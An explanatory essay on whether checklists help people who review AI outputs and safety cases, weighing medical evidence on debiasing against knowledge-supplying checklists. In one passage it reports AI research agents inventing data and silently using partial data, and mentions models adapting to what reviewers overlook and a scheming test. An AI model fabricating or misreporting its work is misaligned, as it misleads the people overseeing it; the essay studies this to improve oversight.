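# Checklists and structured review for people who check AI outputs and safety cases

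## What reviewers check and how they go wrong

A checklist is a short written list that a person works through while doing or checking a task, so that the result depends less on memory. Airline pilots began to use them routinely after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had not released the elevator locks. *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, by the physicians Ely, Graber and Croskerry, recounts that submarine crews, nuclear plant operators and surgical teams now use them too.

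People who check the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are newer candidates for a checklist. They read code, answers, data analyses and safety arguments and decide whether to accept them, and they miss errors. Their checklist could contain questions about their own thinking, or facts about the subject and places to look. Which kind removes more errors is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on why reviewers miss things.

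### One flawed analysis

Suppose an investment fund asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, whether a company's shares became riskier after a new chief executive arrived. The agent downloads daily closing prices for the year before and the year after, computes the standard deviation of daily returns for each year, and reports that daily volatility rose from 2% to 6%. The code runs and the arithmetic is correct. A reviewer must accept or reject the report.

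The flaw is in the data. During the second year the company split its shares ten for one, so each $500 share became ten $50 shares. Nobody lost money, but the raw closing price fell by 90% overnight, and the agent's code counted the fall as a loss. With 250 trading days in a year, one return of −0.9 adds about 0.81/250 = 0.0032 to the variance, while ordinary daily movements of 2% contribute 0.0004. The square root of the sum is 0.06, so the split accounts for the whole reported rise. This case is invented, but *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) has a real example of the same flaw among 271 problems that human reviewers of data analyses raised and four AI reviewing agents all missed. The paper counts 15 of the 271 as depending on knowledge of the domain or the data.

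If the reviewer accepts the report without pointing out its flaw, that is a *miss*. A miss could have quite different causes.

Perhaps the reviewer did not look. They read the summary and the results table, skimmed the code, and never plotted the prices.

The reviewer may also have looked but reasoned badly. They saw the cliff in the price chart and knew what a share split is, but took the cliff for a market panic because they already believed that the new chief executive was reckless. This is *confirmation bias*, looking for or favouring evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who notes a mislabelled axis and stops there shows *search satisficing*, which means ending the search after finding one problem although others remain. A reviewer who sees the cliff but assumes that the agent must have dealt with it shows *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's answer when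 the available evidence should have led them to reject it.

Or the reviewers saw the sudden drop and felt uneasy, but could not say what was wrong because they had never heard of share splits.

The verdict is the same in every case, so a record of verdicts doesn't show which cause produced it. But each reviewer needs different help. Advice to look for disconfirming evidence does little for the uneasy reviewer, who already has doubts but doesn't know how to act on them. An instruction to check that the prices are adjusted for stock splits might lead all of them to the right verdict, but only because whoever wrote it had thought of splits.

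Some reviewers fall in between. They could explain share splits if asked, but do not think of them while reading. One can call this a reasoning failure (they settled on an explanation too soon) or a knowledge failure (what they knew did not come to mind), and much of the disagreement over checklists is about which description is more useful.

Reviewers sometimes miss a flaw because they don't have the material that would reveal it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two AI systems that run research projects from idea to finished paper. Both sometimes invented data or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper, and both favoured experiments that scored well on the test set. When the researchers asked a language model to audit the results for such flaws, it classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone,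 which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and the code. The auditor was a model, but a human reviewer with only the paper lacks the same information, and a checklist can't supply it.

Medicine has used a similar division of causes for two decades. In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) studied one hundred diagnostic errors. They sorted the cognitive ones into faulty data gathering, faulty synthesis and faulty knowledge, as described in the blog post *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005). Faulty synthesis was the most common and faulty knowledge was uncommon. They also found 548 contributing factors in 93 of the cases, nearly six per case, so speaking of a single cause of a miss is a simplification. The proportions of each error type may not carry over to AI, because the study covered internal medicine specialists working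 in their own field, whereas a person who checks an AI system's output may be well outside theirs.

Language models can also notice a flaw without giving it proper weight. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and inserted one methodological flaw into each. The median design was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the words. Models then had to pick the sounder of the two versions. When they picked wrongly, they had often named the flaw but then excused it as standard practice or mistaken the flawed design's greater detail for rigour. The experiment doesn't show whether people do this at a similar rate, because its human participants only checked that the inserted flaws were real.

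### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a real flaw or raise a *false alarm* by reporting one that isn't there. A test of reviewers has to count both mistakes, because anyone can avoid every miss by rejecting everything. The usual way to measure detection is to plant known flaws, called *seeded errors*, in the test material.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the scores that an AI system had given to teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the scores wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 203 peer reviewers of scientific papers did no better, finding about a third of ten major errors.

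When flaws are rare, even a 10% false-alarm rate can make most objections mistaken. If 10 outputs in 100 are flawed, reviewers with EduPanel's rates would catch about 4 of the 10 and wrongly object to 9 of the 90 sound ones, so about two in three objections would be mistaken. A checklist that only made these reviewers more suspicious could help them catch another flaw or two and still leave them worse off, if the people who receive the objections stop taking them seriously.

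Both definitions depend on somebody knowing whether the flaw is there, which can be hard to establish. When Ebadian and colleagues showed trained validators the inserted flaws, the validators declined to confirm 44 of 210. In most of those cases, they agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a harder case. AI agents with opposing viewpoints analysed the same data and reached opposing conclusions, and two of three reviewers with PhD-level training judged 31 of 40 analyses free of major methodological errors. If they were right, they missed nothing in the sense used here, but a reader who saw only one of the analyses could still be misled.

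### Two kinds of checklist, or three

A *debiasing checklist* is a list of questions about the reviewer's own thinking, such as whether they looked only for confirming evidence. A *content checklist* lists subject-specific things to inspect or consider, such as the parts of a heart tracing or the known ways an analysis fails. Zwaan and Staal (2020) make the same distinction in *Evidence on Use of Clinical Reasoning Checklists for Diagnostic Error Reduction*, a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), where debiasing checklists are one example of "process-focused" checklists. According to the brief, a content checklist can either supply knowledge or prompt clinicians to use knowledge they already have, so it can also help a reviewer who knows about share splits but does not think of them.

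The older scheme of Ely and colleagues, from 2011, has three kinds, and much of the later medical research started from it.

Their *general checklist* applies to any patient. The physician takes their own complete history, then pauses for a "diagnostic time out" to ask questions such as "Was I comprehensive?" and to consider whether any bias affected their judgment. Most of the pause is debiasing in the strict sense, but taking one's own history is not, because it addresses a failure to gather information.

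A *differential diagnosis checklist* lists the possible causes of one complaint. For sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat, these include anxiety, pain, fever, anaemia and an overactive thyroid. The checklist marks pulmonary embolus, a blood clot in the lungs, as both a must-not-miss diagnosis and a commonly missed one. Ely had written such lists for 46 complaints and revised them over two years in his clinic. A similar checklist for the share analysis would list reasons a price series can drop overnight: a real loss, a split, a large dividend or a typing error in the data.

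The *cognitive forcing checklist* for a specific disease combines possible diagnoses with required tests and known pitfalls. *Cognitive forcing* means using a rule or prompt to make a person stop and reconsider before settling on an answer. Ely and colleagues compare it to a cash machine that holds back the money until the customer has removed the card. Their example is an ankle injury, where the physician must check for damage to nerves and blood vessels and must remember a possible fracture near the top of the fibula, far from where it hurts. Nearly every item on the list is medical content, although the name suggests a debiasing tool, so readers of the trials have to look at what a checklist contained rather than its name.

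Ely and colleagues present all three kinds of checklist as remedies for bias. For example, they would prompt the physician to consider other diagnoses to counter the tendency to favour whatever comes easily to mind, and a differential diagnosis checklist does this. So if a content checklist reduces errors, that does not show that ignorance caused them. A debiasing checklist may also fail even when bias is causing errors, since people may answer a question about their biases sincerely and stay as biased as before.

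The three physicians made only modest claims for their lists, which they had developed informally and not tested rigorously. In their best anecdote, a 90-year-old woman's breathlessness looked like a flare-up of her lung disease, but the list for breathlessness prompted a blood test and then a scan that showed clots in her lungs. They add that many other uses of the lists changed nothing, and that many raised false alarms, leading to further tests that came back negative.

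### Why the question matters for AI

One use of human judgments of AI outputs is in training, where people rate or compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists "systematic human error" among the problems it wants researchers to solve. Its *Cognitive Science* page says that raters bring idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots, and that the problem is to design evaluation so that these do not push the model in a bad direction. AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that is knowable in principle, and that the model has more expertise on the task than its raters. It therefore takes the raters' lack of knowledge as given and does not list it among their failings. None of AISI's eight example sub-problems concerns a checklist;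 the closest is whether more time to reflect helps or hurts raters.

It matters that the error is systematic. If one rater in five happens to overlook the share split, the other four still prefer the correct analysis, so the training signal favors it. If no rater knows about share splits, adding raters doesn't help, and they may even prefer the flawed report because its result is more striking.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, makes the same complaint from the perspective of psychology. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to.) Decades of research on judgment have documented anchoring, context effects and searches that stop too early. The paper argues that these distortions contaminate the feedback that trains commercial systems, and that hardly anyone has applied the research to the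 rating of free text. A companion paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *AI alignment is a human problem*, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. Limited attention, biased judgment and verification limited by expertise correspond fairly well to not looking, reasoning badly and not knowing. A checklist for finding errors could do little about the other two, contested values and limited counterfactual reasoning.

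Human judgments also serve as grounds for releasing an AI system. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For instance, a developer might cite test results to argue that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. A reviewer then has to decide whether the results support that claim.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) considers what happens when AI agents do much of the research behind such assessments. The paper argues that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. In one example, an agent writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose to the model being tested.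 A reviewer would be unlikely to think of checking the file name, though anyone could see the problem once told. This is a reason to use content checklists, provided somebody has already seen the mistake. The paper also discusses a harder case, research that humans cannot follow at all, for which nobody could write the checklist.

Reviewers' knowledge falls short to varying degrees. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the people who reviewed the agents' papers had written unpublished papers on the same questions, so they were about as well prepared as reviewers can be. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) illustrates the other extreme. It reports that experts with PhDs answer roughly 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model of 2026 answers about 94% correctly. The comparison is imperfect,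 as the article acknowledges, and answering exam questions is not the same as checking an argument. Still, a reviewer who would get a question wrong unaided is poorly placed to notice an error in the model's answer.

### Why the evidence comes from medicine

Few studies have directly tested checklists on people who review AI work. Researchers have mostly varied the software that helps the reviewer. For example, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to find planted errors in a paper written by an AI agent, with or without an AI auditing tool.

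Medicine suits such a test because its experts make many judgments under time pressure and are wrong often enough to study, with common estimates of diagnostic error at 10% to 15%. An autopsy, a later test or the course of the disease often reveals the right answer, so researchers can write up real cases and score doctors' answers against it. Researchers have also run randomised trials of both kinds of checklist, including two studies that compared them directly, by the AHRQ brief's count in 2020.

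Diagnosis also resembles review. A hospital physician often receives a patient who already has a diagnosis, and Ely and colleagues warn that a diagnosis gathers "enormous inertia" once someone has proposed it, so that later physicians discount the alternatives. A reviewer with a finished AI report is in much the same position. But the reviewer has a natural moment to use a checklist, just before signing off, whereas diagnosis can stretch over days or months without such a moment.

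Most of the differences between medical diagnosis and AI review suggest that checklists won't transfer easily. Physicians can draw their lists from textbooks of diseases, but reviewers have no equally settled catalogue of flaws in AI-written work. Unlike a disease, a model that learns from its reviewers' approval may in effect adapt to what they overlook. The medical evidence is also limited. Most of the studies took place in controlled settings unlike ordinary practice, and the AHRQ brief warns that even the modest benefits they found may be overestimates.

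## The case for targeting cognitive biases

Croskerry and Graber, two of the three physicians behind the 2011 checklists, believe that doctors err mainly because of how they think, and much less often because of what they don't know. Part of their evidence is Graber's study of a hundred diagnostic errors, in which faulty synthesis was common and faulty knowledge rare. If they are right, and if people who review AI work err for the same reason, a checklist should above all interrupt the reviewer's thinking.

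This view rests on the *dual-process account* of reasoning. *Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes two ways in which people reach decisions. Type 1 processes are fast, automatic and largely unconscious, and they rely on heuristics, or mental short cuts. Type 2 processes are slow and deliberate and follow explicit rules. Type 1 thinking, or intuition, works well most of the time, and psychologists have a rule of thumb that people spend about 95% of their time in it. But its errors tend to run in predictable directions, which makes them biases, and people seldom correct a judgment they never examined.

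Croskerry and his co-authors claim that only deliberate thought can correct a bias once it has occurred. They don't claim that analysis is always better. A doctor with a dying patient needs to be fast, and a doctor who carefully applies a bad rule still gets a bad answer.

One of their cases concerns a 55-year-old man who arrives at a walk-in clinic near closing time. He has been constipated for four days, his lower back hurts and his legs tingle. The doctor prescribes a stronger laxative. That night the man can't urinate, and an emergency physician suspects pressure on the nerves at the base of his spine. A scan confirms it, and surgeons operate in time to save his bladder function. The three authors blame framing (the patient had described the problem as constipation), search satisficing and premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early. They also concede that nobody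 can tell from such a description which kind of thinking the doctor was using. The description also doesn't show whether the doctor knew what back pain with tingling legs might mean. If he didn't, the case illustrates a lack of knowledge.

### From first impression to revised answer

The share analysis can illustrate how a prompt is supposed to work. The reviewer saw the price fall by 90% overnight and took it for a market panic.

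The reviewer's first impression, "panic", comes to mind without effort and fits what they already thought of the new chief executive.

Next, something has to trigger doubt. This is hard because people who are making a mistake feel the same as when they are right, a point Dhaliwal (2017) takes from the writer Kathryn Schulz in *Premature closure not so fast*. He adds that debiasing requires doctors to diagnose their own minds, which is as fallible as diagnosing the patient. A checklist helps with part of this problem because reviewers have to answer its questions whether or not they feel any doubt.

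Croskerry and colleagues list eleven such questions, adapted from a checklist by Graber, including whether the doctor accepted the first diagnosis that came to mind, whether somebody else suggested it, and whether the doctor slept badly. Four of the eleven, on interruptions, fatigue, sleep and overload, point to "all biases", so a doctor who answers yes learns that something may be wrong but not what. Some of the questions would also be useless in AI review. For example, a reviewer given a finished AI report would always answer yes to whether somebody else suggested the conclusion, so that question couldn't help pick out the dangerous cases.

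The reviewer must then pause, hold back the first answer and treat it as one possibility. That takes time and some willingness to be wrong. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), a companion paper by the same three authors, names overconfidence as perhaps one of the most powerful obstacles and accepts that a doctor may know about a bias and still be unable to overcome the biased judgment.

During the pause, the reviewer searches for alternatives and may think of a share split, but only if they have already heard of share splits. Croskerry and colleagues write that the person must have learned the alternative solutions beforehand and stored them in memory. So even in the leading statement of the bias position, success depends on knowledge, and the two camps disagree about how often reviewers already have it.

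Finally, the reviewer has to test the alternatives and revise the answer only if the evidence favours one of them. In this example, the reviewer would only need to check whether the number of shares rose tenfold on the day of the fall. A prompt can do harm at this stage too, by leading a reviewer to abandon a correct answer.

Because every step has to succeed, the total effect may be small even if the theory is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer with a wrong first answer takes the prompt seriously half the time, thinks of the right alternative in half of those cases, and then accepts it 80% of the time. The checklist would correct 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of the wrong answers. If 30 of 100 reviews start out wrong, it would correct 6. If it also led reviewers to abandon 5% of the 70 right answers, it would add 3.5 errors, for a net gain of 2.5 correct reviews per 100. A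 trial would need thousands of judgments to detect a gain of that size, and most of the medical trials had far fewer.

The strength of the prompt should also matter. *Cognitive debiasing 2* describes forcing functions of varying strength. A strong one is removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody can inject it by mistake. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and gentle encouragement is weaker still. Cognitive forcing depends on the clinician consciously choosing to take the extra step, so a doctor can tick the box without thinking.

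### Guided reflection

The best evidence for interrupting people comes from *guided reflection*, which takes more work than answering questions about bias. The reviewer lists the findings for and against each possible answer, then decides again. For the share analysis, the reviewer would write down "panic", what supports it (a sudden fall) and what counts against it (there was no bad news that day, and the price neither recovered nor fell further). Then they would do the same for a typing error, a large dividend and a split. A reviewer can answer a question such as "Am I biased?" without looking for alternatives, but that search is harder to skip when they have to write the list.

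Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested the procedure against *availability bias*, the tendency to judge a diagnosis likely because it comes easily to mind. The participants were 36 residents (qualified doctors training as specialists) at a hospital in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. They first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. Then they diagnosed eight new cases quickly, by first impression. Four of these looked like cases from the first round but had different correct diagnoses, so a resident who went by resemblance would get them wrong. Finally, the residents diagnosed those four cases again with guided reflection. The scores below are out of 4.

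| Residents | Other cases, first impression | Lookalike cases, first impression | Lookalike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents scored 0.64 points lower on cases that resembled those from the first round than on the other cases. They also gave the first-round diagnosis about twice as often when they had recently seen a similar case. After reflection, they regained 0.48 of the 0.64 points. This is good evidence that a recent experience can mislead a doctor and that the same doctor can often correct the mistake on reflection.

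The experiment is weaker evidence that reflection works by removing bias. The first-year residents improved with reflection too, even though they had shown no availability bias, since they did better on the lookalikes. The residents also reflected only on cases they had already diagnosed once, when they were told to be quick. No group took an unstructured second look, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the written procedure from that of the extra time.

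Mamede, who co-wrote both debiasing papers, has since leaned towards another explanation. In *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, Mamede and Schmidt (2023) tentatively suggest that reflection activates or reorganises what the clinician already knows, so its usefulness depends on how difficult the problem is relative to that knowledge. On this account, guided reflection would help a reviewer who knows about splits but didn't think of them, but not one who has never heard of them.

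Other experiments give stronger evidence that bias causes errors than that reflection corrects them. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) had 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the residents scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled the disease they had read about, and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. A scoping review, *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which availability bias led residents to misdiagnose dengue fever and reflection did not always correct the misdiagnosis.

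Two systematic reviews of the wider literature both favor guided reflection. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2016) assessed 28 studies of trainees and doctors and found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful intervention, across five studies. The reviewers also credited cognitive forcing strategies with improving accuracy and doctors' judgments of their own confidence, though the studies measured success in very different ways and mostly tested doctors early in their careers. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) included 44 studies with 4,380 participants and calculated an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If the unit is the standard deviation, as is usual, the average doctor who reflects would do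 better than about 65% of doctors who don't. Flaws in the studies prevented the reviewers from calculating an effect for any other intervention. They considered immediate feedback and showing doctors how to reflect on contrasting examples promising, but called the effectiveness of the remaining strategies, including debiasing workshops and checklists, unknown.

So the reviews favour guided reflection, which takes time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) describes an editorial on the Rotterdam experiment in which two Boston physicians, Pauker and Wong, raised this problem. They thought that reflection is practical only if doctors use it selectively, and that the experiment left open how to recognise when a useful short cut becomes a harmful bias. A reviewer with two hundred AI outputs to check by evening also has to decide when to reflect.

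### Trials of bias prompts

Much of the appeal of a debiasing checklist is that it is quick. Trials of warnings about bias without the written analysis have mostly found no benefit.

Sherbino, an emergency physician at McMaster University, and his colleagues randomised senior medical students on an emergency medicine rotation to receive either case-based teaching on cognitive forcing strategies or no such teaching. Both groups then diagnosed written cases, and their error rates did not differ. This account comes from *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (2024), a paper by Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues that argues against debiasing. The paper lists several further trials with the same result, including one by Sibbald and colleagues on reading electrocardiograms. Dhaliwal also says that Sherbino's teaching did not work.

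O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) ran the trial that comes closest to testing a checklist, reported in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. Their tool is the mnemonic SLOW. S stands for "Sure?", L for looking again at what is lacking and what links the findings, O for considering the opposite, and W for the worst-case scenario. They wrote ten short cases, each intended to trigger a particular bias, and put them online for volunteers ranging from medical students to senior doctors. A random half read a short introduction to SLOW and had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case before moving on.

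The doctors with the checklist got 2.8 of the ten cases right on average (a 72% error rate), and those without it got 3.1 (69%). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers with the checklist to 0.45 more. The checklist is therefore unlikely to raise the average by one case in ten, but it could still raise it by a third of a case.

Chance could explain the difference between the groups in every case. With the checklist, 17 of 37 doctors solved the confirmation-bias case, compared with 14 of 37 without it. The checklist group also did better on the search-satisficing case (14 to 9), but worse on the overconfidence case (9 to 14) and the framing case (6 to 12). Only one of the 74 doctors solved the base-rate case, which tests whether people allow for how common something is to begin with. O'Sullivan and Schofield say that none of their cases needed advanced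 knowledge, but when nearly everyone fails a statistical question, it seems at least as likely that they didn't know the method as that they were in a hurry.

The trial has a serious weakness. About three quarters of the 300 recruits quit early or gave unusable answers, leaving 74 participants to compare when the researchers had wanted 168. Those who stayed may have been unusually careful already, so a reminder to be careful could hardly have improved their work.

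O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 other doctors and students to think aloud as they solved the cases, most of them with the tool. These participants liked it. Some went back and reconsidered how they had framed the problem, and many who had the diagnosis wrong still made safer plans for the patient. If that benefit is real, counting correct diagnoses would miss it. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI's analysis might never identify the share split but still ask for a second analysis before the fund acts on the first. However, the researchers had known some of the interviewees for years, and they acknowledge that their own confirmation bias might tempt them to explain away the trial.

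At least one study supports teaching people about cognitive biases. According to *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences*, a 2026 teaching guide, Chew and colleagues gave final-year medical students five cases with common biases built in, and students who had learned about biases and debiasing did significantly better than a comparison group. The researchers did not assign students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

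### The defenders' replies

Many doctors still teach debiasing. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency residents, Ginsburg (2025) describes the research on bias training as mixed but tending to show a benefit. People who hold this view have several answers to the failed trials.

One objection is that the training was too short. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, say that biases are deeply rooted, so any remedy must be "explicit, forceful and sustained", will probably require several different interventions, and will need lifelong upkeep. This is a fair objection to the SLOW trial, where doctors read a brief introduction and used the tool for about 25 minutes. But it also counts against debiasing checklists, because a checklist is itself a brief intervention. If only years of training can overcome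 a bias, a list of questions won't do it. The residents in Rotterdam improved within a single experiment, so a procedure can help without long training if it makes people do the analysis.

Research on training outside medicine gives the defenders only limited support. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* reports that explaining biases to people, or giving them strategies to cope, does not seem to improve decisions much beyond the narrow focus of the training. It suggests this is partly because people like to think their decisions are already good and so resist correction, and it proposes teaching by analogy. Guided reflection may carry over somewhat better. In *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024), students who had learned the procedure later recalled more of the features relevant to their diagnoses in the first three new cases, but not in the last three,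 which were the difficult ones.

Another reply is that written cases are artificial. Anonymous volunteers on a website can answer carelessly without harming a patient, and O'Sullivan and Schofield recommend that the next trial take place in a clinic. But Mamede and colleagues and Chew also used written cases, so anyone who dismisses the failures for this reason has to dismiss the successes too. Artificial cases should also make a debiasing tool look more effective than it would be in ordinary work. The researchers had put a bias in each SLOW case, and about 70% of answers were wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. Many errors in ordinary work have other causes, so the same tool would have less to correct.

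Defenders can also argue that the prompts came at the wrong time. In the SLOW trial, doctors saw the checklist after the case, when they had probably made up their minds. But guided reflection in Rotterdam also came after a first diagnosis, and it helped. Timing may better explain why Sherbino's teaching failed, if his students had to notice for themselves when to use what they had learned, a step Dhaliwal thinks is difficult.

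The more convincing defence is that the doctors never really paused. Those with the SLOW checklist took 113 seconds longer over all ten cases, about eleven seconds a case, and even that difference could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people clicked through the prompts. If they did, the trial provides little evidence on whether reconsidering helps. It does suggest that a checklist can fail to make people reconsider. The researchers point out that doctors who ignore a tool at home may well ignore it on a busy ward.

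These trials therefore support the dual-process account more than the debiasing checklist. Biases can cause errors, and people can correct some of those errors when a procedure makes them write out the evidence for several answers. There is little evidence so far that asking people whether they might be biased reduces errors.

### Debiasing in AI safety work

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, apply the case for targeting cognitive biases to people who build, study and regulate AI. The two cognitive scientists, from Carleton University in Canada, review the literature bias by bias, asking how each might distort decisions about AI and what might counteract it. They suggest remedies for individuals and for organisations.

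Most of the paper's remedies require people to produce something, such as a list or a written record. To counter availability bias, the paper recommends listing many options before committing to one, and suggests that an organisation could require its developers to document several potential risks before choosing which safety mechanisms to work on. For hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along, it recommends recording predictions and the reasons for them. For anchoring, where a first number or opinion pulls later estimates towards it, the paper says that awareness of the problem is not an effective remedy. Training people to generate several reasons why the anchor was irrelevant to the question did work in an experiment by Adame. This fits the medical results fairly well.

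As one example, Roy-Stang and Davies say that evaluators may see a pattern in an AI system's behaviour that is only chance. They recommend robust statistical tests. That is sensible, but a reviewer has to know which test to use, so a checklist item that named the test would count as content.

Letting people confer produced some of the most striking results that Roy-Stang and Davies cite. In a well-known puzzle, people read a description of a woman named Linda and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. In one replication, 58% of people made this mistake. Small payments for accuracy reduced this to 33%, and consulting two other participants reduced it to 17%. None of the bias prompts in the medical trials helped nearly as much. But someone who sees the mistake about Linda can prove it to the others in a sentence, and a doubt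 about a safety case is rarely so easy to settle. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test whether these biases and remedies work as predicted among people who make decisions about AI.

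## The case for supplying knowledge

Asking reviewers whether they might be biased still leaves them to find the right answer. Norman, Eva, Monteiro, Sherbino and Zwaan, who study how doctors reason, think this is why bias prompts do so little. They think most diagnostic errors happen because the doctor doesn't know or recall something relevant. They accept that bias plays some part, and Norman concedes that existing research can't show how large that part is.

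These researchers agree that people have a fast and a slow way of thinking, but they don't blame the fast one for errors. Pelaccia and colleagues, who include Norman and Sherbino, compare the two ways of thinking to engines and knowledge to fuel. Intuition retrieves similar past cases and deliberate analysis applies learned rules, so either can fail when the doctor has too little knowledge to draw on. *Diagnostic error and clinical reasoning* (Norman and Eva, 2010) had earlier reviewed the evidence on the cognitive origins of diagnostic errors. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, puts knowledge at the centre of diagnostic expertise.

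If biased intuition causes most errors, doctors should do better when they slow down, and knowing more should help little. If missing knowledge causes most of them, experienced doctors should make fewer errors, and hurrying should do little harm.

The evidence on speed mostly favours the knowledge account. In several experiments, researchers told some doctors to be thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and both groups were about equally accurate. Pelaccia and colleagues also describe a study in which the time allowed for a diagnosis ranged from one second to twenty. With more time, participants caught slightly more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, so their accuracy hardly changed after five seconds. In one experiment, however, extreme time pressure increased errors among novices.

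The evidence on experience is more mixed. Sherbino found that doctors were more accurate if they had scored well on the national licensing exam or had seen more cases of the disease in question. But most studies find that accuracy falls slightly with a doctor's age, so years of practice are a poor guide to who has the relevant knowledge.

Monteiro ran an experiment that comes close to separating doubt from knowledge. Residents diagnosed cases as quickly as they could and then chose which ones to review. They had been slower on the cases they got wrong and chose to review those more often, so they had some sense that something was off. Yet they changed only 8% of their wrong diagnoses. They were in much the same position as the uneasy reviewer who has never heard of share splits. The experiment can't rule out that some residents knew the right answer and stuck with the wrong one anyway.

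Pelaccia and colleagues use "knowledge" to mean mainly experience, a large store of remembered cases. They therefore recommend teaching with mixed examples of different diseases, so that learners have to tell them apart. They cite an experiment in which students who learned to read heart tracings this way were about 50% more accurate on a new test. A checklist can't supply experience, so even if the knowledge account is right, trials still have to show that content checklists work.

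### Naming a bias after the fact

Much of the evidence that bias causes most errors comes from looking back at cases that went wrong. The best-known example, Graber's study of a hundred diagnostic errors, attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge, according to Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*.

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues tested whether people can make such judgments reliably. They asked 37 physicians to read eight written cases and pick the biases in each from a list. Pelaccia and colleagues report that the physicians came from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew more about bias than most doctors do. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians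 found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, although the reasoning was the same. They also didn't agree on which biases were present. The measure of agreement for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is what chance would produce. *Using case vignettes*, a study of acute care, also concludes that knowing the outcome affects how doctors judge a case in retrospect.

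This weakens Graber's study, because its reviewers knew that every diagnosis in it had been wrong. But it doesn't show that ignorance was the real cause, because hindsight could just as easily distort a judgment about what a doctor should have known.

Zwaan had tried to avoid the effect of hindsight in an earlier study, published in 2012. Her team reviewed the records of successive patients with breathing problems, whether or not anything had gone wrong, which is a better sample than a collection of known mistakes. They found signs of insufficient knowledge behind some of the poor decisions and no evidence that biases had caused the errors. But a patient's record seldom shows what the doctor knew, so the reviewers had to infer the cause here too.

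People who favour debiasing have a reasonable reply to the 2017 result. Many named biases overlap, so if one physician calls a mistake anchoring and another calls it premature closure, they may both be right that the doctor settled too early. The cases were also hard to label, because the researchers had chosen ones that had two equally likely diagnoses and showed no particular bias. And the experiments in which residents misdiagnosed a disease after reading about a similar one don't depend on anyone's retrospective judgment.

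Doctors who examine their own errors may do better, since they remember some of what they were thinking. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents each presented one of their own cases and named 3.7 biases on average, most often anchoring. Colleagues in the audience named similar biases. But 11 of the 24 residents said gaps in their knowledge had contributed, a far higher share than Graber's 3%. Residents know less than specialists, and they may also be better able than an outside reviewer to say what they didn't know.

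The 2017 study weakens the case for a checklist that asks reviewers to identify their own bias. If interested physicians with a list in front of them can't agree on which bias a written case shows, a reviewer in the middle of a task is unlikely to diagnose their own.

### Knowledge as protection against bias

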